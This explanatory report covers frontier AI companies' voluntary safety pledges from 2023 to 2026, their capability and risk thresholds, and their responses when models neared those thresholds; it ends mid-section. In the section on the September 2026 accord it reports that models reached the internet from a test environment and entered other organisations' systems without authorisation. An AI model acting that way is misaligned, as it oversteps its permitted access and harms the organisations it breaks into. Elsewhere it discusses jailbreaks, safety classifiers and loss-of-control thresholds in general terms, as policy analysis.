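# Safety thresholds, model evaluations and information sharing: what leading AI companies have agreed to and what they do

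## What have the leading AI companies agreed to?

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models have joined a series of voluntary safety pledges, most of them brokered by governments. The pledges deal largely with severe harms, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, breaks into computer systems or escapes its developer's control. The pledges are not legally binding, and companies that break them are not fined.

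A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of the day, or models close to them. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory builds Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Microsoft and Amazon also train models, and they rent computing power to other developers. Nvidia mainly designs chips but also trains its own models. Companies outside the United States have also signed some of the pledges. They include Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, and Zhipu AI in China.

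### Thresholds, evaluations and information sharing

A threshold is a limit that a developer sets in advance and will not go beyond without stronger protection. Some companies use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, such as guide an untrained person through making a known weapon. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, whatever the model's abilities.

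Evaluations are tests of a model, and the most important ones here are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. A related practice is red-teaming, where testers act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave.

Information sharing means that a developer tells a rival company, a government or the public what it has learned about what its models can do, how they failed and how users got around the safeguards. Developers usually inform the public through a system card, a document they publish alongside a new model to report its capabilities, evaluations and safeguards.

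Safety thresholds, model evaluations and information sharing are like the safety measures for a road bridge. The threshold is the posted weight limit, the evaluation is weighing a lorry before it crosses, and information sharing is warning the owners of similar bridges about a crack. Without the limit, lorries could still be weighed, but nobody would have to turn any back.

What a company has promised in a voluntary pledge depends largely on the verb. A company that "commits to" a test has promised to run it, while one that will "work toward" something has promised only effort, and a few meetings may be enough to meet that promise. "Aim to" is weaker still, because a company can miss an aim without breaking its pledge.

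### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) joined that September, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, the administration presented the commitments as an interim measure before formal regulation. The companies said they meant to keep them until rules on substantially the same issues came into force.

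The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* contains the full list. The companies agreed to red-team their models, work toward sharing information, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reward outsiders who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

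Companies use firm language on testing. They "commit to" internal and external red-teaming, with attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and a model's capacity to copy itself. But where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the company's own best existing model. The detailed red-teaming regime applies to major public releases, not to internal deployment, where only the company itself uses the model.

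The commitment on information sharing is worded more weakly in its heading than in the paragraph beneath it. Companies commit to establish or join a forum where they can develop shared standards, and which "can facilitate" the exchange of information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They firmly promise only to belong to a forum, and the members decide whether to share anything of substance through it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded one, the Frontier Model Forum, within days of the commitments. The companies were more definite about reporting to the public. They commit to publish a report for every significant new public release within scope, including the safety evaluations they ran. But they may leave out results on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose, and each company makes that judgement for itself.

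The eight commitments include no thresholds. A developer could test a model, find that it gave real help to a weapon-maker, and release it anyway without clearly breaking any of them. The next two rounds of diplomacy partly filled this large gap.

### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. On the second day, a group of governments and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, backed a plan to test new models before and after release. The companies had previously promised to test their own models and to bring in experts of their choice. They now accepted that governments should also have a part in the testing, especially where national security was at stake. The British hosts recorded this understanding in a chair's statement, which nobody signed. It included no thresholds,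 and no company committed to handing over a particular model by a particular date.

The Seoul commitments followed on 21 May 2024 and remain the most demanding of the voluntary texts. Sixteen organisations accepted them at the start. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia joined later, bringing the total to the twenty listed in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

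The signatories agreed to develop and deploy their models responsibly and to demonstrate this by publishing a safety framework, meaning a company policy on severe risks, before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out what the framework must contain. Each company must name thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It must explain how it chose them, give specific examples of situations that would cross them, and say in advance what it will do when a model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

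This kind of promise is called an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a stated threshold, the company will either have stated safeguards in place or stop work. The 2023 list contains no commitment like this. It covers development as well as release, so a company can't avoid it by keeping a dangerous model in-house.

The commitments leave several decisions to the companies. Each company sets its own thresholds. It should do so "with input from trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate", but it doesn't need any government's approval. It may base the thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or some mixture of these. Developers also judge for themselves whether they can go ahead, which they may do "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The signatories note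 that the science is young and that their approaches "may evolve", so a company can change its thresholds and still comply with the letter of the commitments, provided that it tells the public what changed and why.

The companies agreed to assess risks before they deploy a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They "should also consider" results from independent evaluators and governments, again as appropriate. None of this obliges a developer to let an outsider test anything. The companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and civil society are involved in assessing their models.

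The commitments on information sharing changed least. The signatories repeat the 2023 wording, "to work toward information sharing". They add public transparency about how they carry out the commitments, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Companies "should" still share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors such as their home government. This is a meaningful addition because it identifies who should receive those details, but it sets no timetable and doesn't list what to share.

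### The White House accord of September 2026

More than two years later, on 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, "super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general.

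Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, are not among the signatories.

The accord came after a bad summer. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. That history explains a good deal of the wording. Most of the text appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), and it consists of four "layers of controls and audits":

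1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes what is wrong.
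3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the teams and auditors and makes sure that problems get fixed.

The signatories write that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law ever requires these steps. The accord sets no thresholds and includes no promise to hold back a model, so it is weaker than the Seoul commitments on that point. The Seoul commitments still stand, and all six companies have signed them, Nvidia later than the other five. The accord is stronger on evaluation in one respect, because every signatory must bring in an outsider. But the outsider judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", so lax controls that work as designed could pass. The companies have yet to agree on what adequate controls look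 like, which leaves the audits without a common standard, but have promised to meet regularly and work out standards.

Within each company, information goes mainly from the teams and the auditor up to the board. None of the four layers includes telling the government or the public anything. On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Within two weeks the force had told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The companies had not offered to do this in the accord.

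Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball noted the next day, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that no one had announced a way to enforce it. Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start".

### The deadlines of 3 December 2026

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the task force met the companies, and the White House published five dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The verbs below come from a Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which quotes the White House statement at length.

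| Date | Step | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | "agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim to" |

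Only the board committee meeting is an aim. The White House's sentence applies "will aim" to that item alone, although *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) applies it to the whole package.

Several of the most important steps have no deadline. Each company must hire an auditor and publish a plan for its controls by 31 December, but there is no date by which the audit must be finished or the controls fully working. The plan must cover "critical areas", which, as Faisal observes, remain undefined, although the September text gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples. The standards due in January are "internal", so the six companies could each meet that deadline with a different standard.

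The accord is voluntary and has no enforcement mechanism, so there is no penalty for missing a deadline. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but also reports that any repercussions are unknown. The only consequence seems to be embarrassment. That may still have some effect, since by 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, a more specific question than any earlier pledge allowed on a fixed date.

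The December documents list SpaceX, the rocket company, where the September accord lists xAI. Both names refer to the same signatory, because SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. Musk runs both companies, and SpaceX, as the parent company, is now responsible for the promise he signed on xAI's behalf.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest text, the Dumfries House Principles on AI, is also the loosest. In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, spent the autumn turning the conversation into ten principles, which it published on 4 December, the day after the White House announced its deadlines. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part, according to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the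 Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

The principles describe AI as an engine of human progress that must serve people and the environment. Power over it should not go unaccountable, its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, and it should open up work and education. Three principles come close to the subject of safety testing, as summarised by Constantin (2026) in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*: caution at the frontier is common sense, humans must stay accountable where the stakes are highest, and AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". The principles are typically worded as what "should" happen. They contain no threshold or test and name no recipient for any information, though the call for caution could be read as support for thresholds and "transparent" as support for information sharing.

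It is unclear whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse, drawing on the BBC, calls the companies signatories, but *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the document has no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation refers only to people who "contributed" and says it does not intend to prescribe a system of regulation. It is therefore safer to treat the principles as a statement that the companies helped to write and have welcomed. John Lazar, president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering, also welcomed them and said it was up to his profession to turn them into "responsible practice".

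### From signing to proof

Lazar's remark applies to all five texts. A company that signs a pledge accepts it, meaning that it publicly endorses a concept. To implement the pledge, the company must also adopt a definite rule, follow it, and be able to show that it did. The move from acceptance to implementation can be divided into four steps, illustrated here with a threshold for biological weapons.

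1. The company endorses the concept. It agrees, as the Seoul signatories did, that some risks are intolerable and that it should say where they begin.
2. It writes a definite rule. The rule states which ability counts, which test will detect it, what safeguards must follow, and by when. A fair check is whether two outsiders who saw the same test result would agree on what the company now had to do.
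3. It follows the rule. It runs the test when it said it would, and it applies the safeguards even if that delays a release.
4. It lets others verify this. Somebody who does not depend on the company's goodwill sees enough of the model, the results and the internal records to confirm or deny the company's account.

Companies can fall short at any of these steps. Some took the first but missed the Seoul deadline for the second. In March 2025, a month after frameworks were due, METR listed twelve published frameworks, including a draft from xAI, and six signatories with none. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its own devices. A published framework may also be too vague to pass the two-outsiders check, and the public usually has only the company's word that it has taken the third step. The requirement for external auditors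 by 31 December is the first attempt in any of these pledges to make every signatory take the fourth. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's board, and the accord does not require the company to publish their findings.

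## What is a safety threshold, and why do companies define it differently?

Companies agreed in the Seoul commitments to set thresholds for severe risks, but each company can choose what to measure. It can measure how much computing power was used to train a model, what the model can do, or how much harm is likely to result. The choice matters because a model can be far above the threshold on one measure and far below it on another.

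### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ operations. Above that number, the law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. Anyone who knows how many chips ran, how fast and for how long can calculate the total. 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would pass the limit in about 29 days. A company can even calculate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test.

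But compute measures the effort that went into training a model, not the abilities that resulted. Two models of the same size can differ greatly in their knowledge of virology, depending on what their developers trained them on. Better methods also let developers get the same abilities from less computing. Anthropic (2026) made this point in a June proposal for legislation, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic added that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold for capabilities might make sense. Compute is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which models need testing, but a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

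A capability threshold applies to a dangerous skill whether it came from the model's size, better data or a better training method. But the developer has to find the skill by testing, and a test can miss it. Capability thresholds also don't account for the circumstances in which a model is used. A model used only inside a laboratory has the same capabilities as a copy on a public website, but far fewer people can misuse it.

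A company using a risk threshold might refuse to release any model that increases, by more than a stated amount, the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands. Unlike the other measures, a risk threshold accounts for how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed, how bad the result would be and how many attempts the safeguards would stop. Somebody has to estimate all of these, and there is little evidence about attacks that have almost never happened.

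Most companies use capability thresholds and justify them by pointing to risk. Google DeepMind, for example, uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks clause by clause, quotes similar language from several other companies.

### How an if-then commitment works

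A threshold has an effect only once a company attaches a consequence to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a typical if-then commitment on biological and chemical weapons.

To set a safety threshold, a company starts with a threat scenario. In OpenAI's scenario, AI increases the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks that use known biological or chemical agents and have no government backing. The company then asks what a model would have to be able to do to bring this about, and that capability becomes the threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can give meaningful help to a "novice" in creating a known threat.

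OpenAI cannot safely test whether a model helps novices build weapons by having them try, so it needs a warning test. This is a set of safer tasks, such as answering expert questions about laboratory work, that should indicate when a model may have reached the threshold. If it has, OpenAI requires security controls to protect the model from theft, and protections against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it.

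Finally, the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

A mistake at any step can make the other steps ineffective. A company that imagines only lone novices won't test whether its model helps a trained team. A company with the right scenario may still use a test that is too easy or too hard, and so add safeguards too early or too late. The wording of the threshold matters most, because it determines what people look for in every later step.

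OpenAI has a tier above High, "Critical", for capabilities that create a new kind of threat. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical also requires them during development. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these levels start a proportionate assessment when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

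### Who has published a framework

In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver, G42 and Magic. Its March 2025 list had the same twelve. No company based in mainland Europe or China is on either list. The Seoul signatories missing from both include Mistral AI in France, and Zhipu AI, Minimax and 01.AI in China.

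Not every framework contains a threshold. METR found capability thresholds in nine frameworks, but not in Naver's, Cohere's or Nvidia's. Cohere's framework deals with harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, which are serious but far less severe than a pandemic.

Companies also rewrite these documents often, which makes them awkward to compare. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, its fifth version of the year. Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework, but the November safety report quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) still uses the High and Critical tiers.

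### Biological weapons

The companies agree that an AI model shouldn't help someone cause a biological catastrophe, but they disagree about whose abilities to worry about, how much help is too much, and what to compare that help with. Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with a model and what they can do without it.

| Framework | Who gets the help | How much help counts | Compared with |
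|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 3.4, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | The model can "significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it | No stated baseline |
| Anthropic 3.4, novel weapons | A well-funded team, including recent PhDs | The model can replace a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI 2, High | A "novice" with basic relevant training | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
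| OpenAI 2, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | The model enables a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process alone | No stated baseline |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | People with low to medium resources | Uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Meta, 2025 framework | Small groups with low or moderate skill, and well-funded experts | The model would "uniquely enable" one of several attack scenarios | Whatever else is available |

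The Google DeepMind and Meta rows give the wording that METR collected in December 2025, and both companies have since published new versions. xAI doesn't fit the table well. METR describes xAI's framework as heavily reliant on numerical test scores, and its thresholds cover malicious use, including biological weapons. But xAI says only that it "may utilize" these thresholds, which is much weaker than promising to use them.

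A model might help a well-funded team of trained microbiologists produce a known and very dangerous pathogen, but be useless to beginners. It wouldn't meet Anthropic's threshold for known weapons or OpenAI's High threshold, because both concern people with basic training. It also wouldn't meet the higher threshold at either company, because the pathogen isn't new. But Meta's 2025 framework lists this exact scenario, and under Microsoft's framework the model would be rated at least "medium", which covers helping someone with a PhD develop a known threat. So the same test results could lead one company to respond and another to do nothing, with both following their own rules.

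Small differences in wording can also affect when a company has to act. OpenAI's High threshold covers helping someone "create" a weapon, while Anthropic's covers helping someone make or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it. If a model were good at explaining how to grow a biological agent but bad at explaining how to spread it, OpenAI would have to act, but Anthropic could argue that the model was still well short of its threshold.

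The companies also have different disasters in mind. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic describes catastrophic risk more loosely, giving as examples threats to humanity's existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It is more specific about novel weapons, where it means events at least as bad as COVID-19. An attack that killed 5,000 people would clearly be severe by OpenAI's definition, but it might not be catastrophic by Anthropic's.

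Some of these differences come from disagreement about where the danger lies. A company can reasonably worry most about beginners, because there are so many of them, or about experts, because they are more likely to succeed. Anthropic has changed its own higher threshold. In 2025 it concerned help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Since May 2026 it has concerned the scarcity of top specialists, of whom Anthropic supposes there are hundreds. The company said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about.

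But companies also benefit from higher thresholds, which mean fewer delays and cheaper safeguards, and the people who run the companies make the final decision. At OpenAI, the leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the "ultimate determination" about risk and what to do next. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Anthropic says that outside bodies should probably judge such matters in the end, for every leading developer.

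### Automated AI research

An AI system that can do AI research could help build its own successor, which could build a better one. If that happened fast enough, every other dangerous capability might arrive before anyone had prepared for it. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for this and have tried to quantify it.

OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model reaches Critical if it is a research agent better than any human scientist. It also reaches Critical if it produces a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, four weeks) and keeps up that pace for several months.

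Anthropic has a single threshold, which a model can reach in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend looks likely to speed up further. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year triple the computing they use and triple the efficiency of their methods, a ninefold gain overall. At twice the pace, they would make two years of such progress in one, an 81-fold gain (nine times nine).

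If AI tripled the pace of progress for a year and the trend was still steepening, that would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's, which is a fivefold speed-up. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* uses the same comparison as evidence that OpenAI's threshold is too permissive.

Anthropic's version also has a gap, which the company introduced deliberately in July 2026. Suppose that progress would have slowed to half its old pace because the easy discoveries had run out, but AI kept it at the old pace. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would be without AI. Under the July wording, this doesn't meet the threshold, since the overall rate hasn't gone up. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may simply continue, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of a runaway acceleration. That is defensible, but it means a company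 could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A lower threshold might give an earlier warning, and Anthropic used to have one. From March 2025 its policy included a level for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but that ruling it out had become difficult and needed more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite. The current policy has no entry-level threshold, though it says that earlier or more measurable thresholds may be sensible additions.

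The other three companies are harder to compare. Google DeepMind has a set of critical levels for machine-learning research. METR's December 2025 list shows no automated-research threshold for Meta or xAI. xAI covers loss of control, and Meta has done so since April 2026. Loss of control is a related but different danger, because a model might do exactly what its developer asked and still speed up research so much that the developer could not keep up with the results.

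### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows how much the kind of threshold matters. All of the numbers here are invented.

Suppose a person who attempts a biological attack has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 0.3% chance with a new model. The model triples the chance of success, adding 0.2 percentage points per attempt. The risk it adds in a year is those 0.2 points multiplied by the number of attempts that year.

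With five attempts a year, the added risk is about 1% a year. With one attempt every twenty years, or 0.05 a year, it is 0.01%. If society will tolerate an added risk of 0.1% a year, we can compare that limit with two capability thresholds of the sort that companies write.

| Rule | Five attempts a year | One attempt in twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 0.1% added risk a year | Broken, by a factor of ten | Met, by a factor of ten |
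| No "significant uplift" | Arguable | Arguable |
| A novice can't do it end to end | Met | Met |

Only the risk threshold gives different results for the two cases. Whether the uplift is "significant" is arguable, because the model triples the success rate but adds only two successes per thousand attempts. Either way, a company would reach the same answer in both columns, even though one risk is a hundred times the other. Under the novice rule, 997 attempts in a thousand still fail with the model's help, so nobody would claim that a novice can now complete the task end to end, and the model passes even where it adds ten times the tolerable risk.

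The baseline can also change the answer. Suppose the extra 0.2 points come from twenty models, released in turn by different companies, and each adds 0.01 points to what the previous ones made possible. With five attempts a year, each release adds 0.05% a year. That is half of the tolerance, so every company can release its model, but together they add the same 1% a year. This can happen when companies compare a model with whatever is already on the market. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's "tools available in 2021", avoids the problem because companies compare each new model with a world that had none of them. The drawback is that a company may have to restrict a model that makes no practical difference, since an attacker could use somebody else's.

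### Should thresholds be numbers?

Critics say that outsiders can't check a threshold made of words like "significant" and "meaningful". The Federation of American Scientists has faulted the companies' frameworks for underspecified risk thresholds. Thresholds that include numbers can also be hard to check, as OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement shows. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the company hasn't defined a "generational" improvement, explained how to compare one release with another, or said how long "several months" is. The essay proposes that OpenAI should stop when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half of the time.

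Developers reply that they can't yet estimate the probabilities, and that giving an inaccurate number would be worse than describing the risk accurately in words. In a passage METR quotes, Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the understanding of AI risk is still "nascent and evolving". Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

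Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required a sixfold safety margin between the models it tested and the danger level. A year later, the company admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish that margin, and that its methods couldn't predict the margin with confidence. It dropped the number and now recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that risk is low, though it concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

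In the worked example, the critics are right about the wording. Two honest reviewers could disagree about whether the same tripling was "significant", and neither could prove the other wrong.

The developers are right about the probabilities. The answer depends entirely on the number of attempts per year, which testing a model can't measure. Even the tripling from 0.1% to 0.3% would be hard to observe. To detect it reliably, a researcher would need a trial with about 7,800 people in each group, one with the model and one without, all trying to carry out an attack. Evaluators instead have to measure smaller, safer steps and guess how these affect the chance of success.

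Still, this seems to me a weaker defence of vague wording than developers make it out to be.

With these figures, the model exceeds the tolerance if there is more than one attempt every two years, so the company only needs to judge whether attempts will be more frequent than that. It could publish that rate and its reasons for expecting fewer attempts, which an intelligence agency or a rival's safety team could then dispute. They couldn't do so if the company defined its threshold only as "significant uplift", because that phrase doesn't include an assumption about how often attempts occur.

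xAI and Magic both rely heavily on numerical thresholds for capabilities, which are easier to check than numerical thresholds for risk because an outsider can rerun a test and see whether a model scored above the limit. But the score may be a poor guide to the harm. A model might pass a two-month time horizon on programming tasks and still be bad at choosing research questions, or it might greatly speed up research while falling short of two months. A numerical threshold would probably work best as a point at which a company must stop, investigate and show that going further is safe.

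The EU's Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act, takes a similar middle course. In the text that METR quotes, signatories promise to define tiers of risk by what models can do, and may add estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and each risk must have at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Otherwise a company's models could pass its last threshold just as they became most dangerous. OpenAI's framework now has no higher tier left for cybersecurity, because GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have both reached Critical, the highest.

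## What have companies done when a model reached a threshold?

When a model may have reached a threshold, its developer has to decide whether its own rules apply and what they require. Since May 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have several times added safeguards in this situation, usually without establishing that the model had the dangerous ability. OpenAI and xAI have also released models in ways that critics say broke the companies' own rules.

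### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of the numbered levels of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy. All its earlier models had run under the weaker ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and protecting their weights from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 was meant to hold against sophisticated non-state attackers.

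According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company had to apply the higher safety level if a model reached a capability threshold, or if it had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below one. The threshold here concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3 safeguards. It couldn't yet conclude the same about Claude Opus 4, so it applied them. The same evaluation process led Anthropic to release Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

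The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations as they happen and block a narrow range of information about weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, methods that repeatedly get around a model's safeguards. It put more than 100 security controls in place to protect the model's weights. One required two people to authorise access, and another limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Model weights are so large that slowing their transfer gives staff time to notice a theft.

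Anthropic presented this as a proactive choice, and said its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But by its own summary of the rule, once Anthropic couldn't show that Opus 4 was well below the threshold, it had to apply ASL-3 or hold the model back until it could. The post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* cites a TIME article that put the evidence more strongly, reporting that safety evaluators had found that the model might be able to help novices build biological weapons.

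The rule therefore worked, in the sense that an unresolved test led Anthropic to add real safeguards before release. Anthropic avoided a long delay because it had begun preparing the safeguards before it needed them. The safeguards were also narrow, and Anthropic didn't design them to stop every jailbreak. It kept the option of removing them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

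Anthropic also wrote a risk report for Opus 4 as practice, although it had determined that the model was below its next threshold for automated AI research. It expected to need this kind of report for models above that threshold. The company asked METR to review the report, which Anthropic (2025) published in October as a pilot.

### OpenAI's first High rating

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could use a web browser and a computer terminal to carry out tasks for its user. It was the first product that OpenAI rated as High capability in biology (Fortune, 2025). The rating triggered the safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires at that level.

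OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and calls the High classification precautionary. Test scores alone can't explain the classification, because *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* found that the agent performed about as well as o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had released without a High rating. OpenAI may have rated the agent High because it has a browser and terminal, which could make it more useful to an attacker than its test scores suggest, or because the company had become more cautious about similar evidence.

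The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends that other developers copy the practice of classifying a system as High without definitive evidence. The decision also meant that OpenAI had to rely on its safeguards to argue that its models were safe, when it had previously argued that they weren't capable enough to be dangerous.

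OpenAI later treated the GPT-5 thinking model as High in biology too, and the rating soon became routine, though test results remained mixed. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), every model shown beat the median expert's 22.1% on questions about fixing virology experiments. OpenAI applied the High safeguards even though every model fell short of the median expert's 42% on a test that asks for the error in a published laboratory procedure.

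A developer can also limit who gets a model, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it gave selected organisations access to Mythos instead of releasing it to the general public. Restricted access is particularly useful in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much the same skill to find flaws. If defenders get the model first, they have some time to repair their systems.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

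OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

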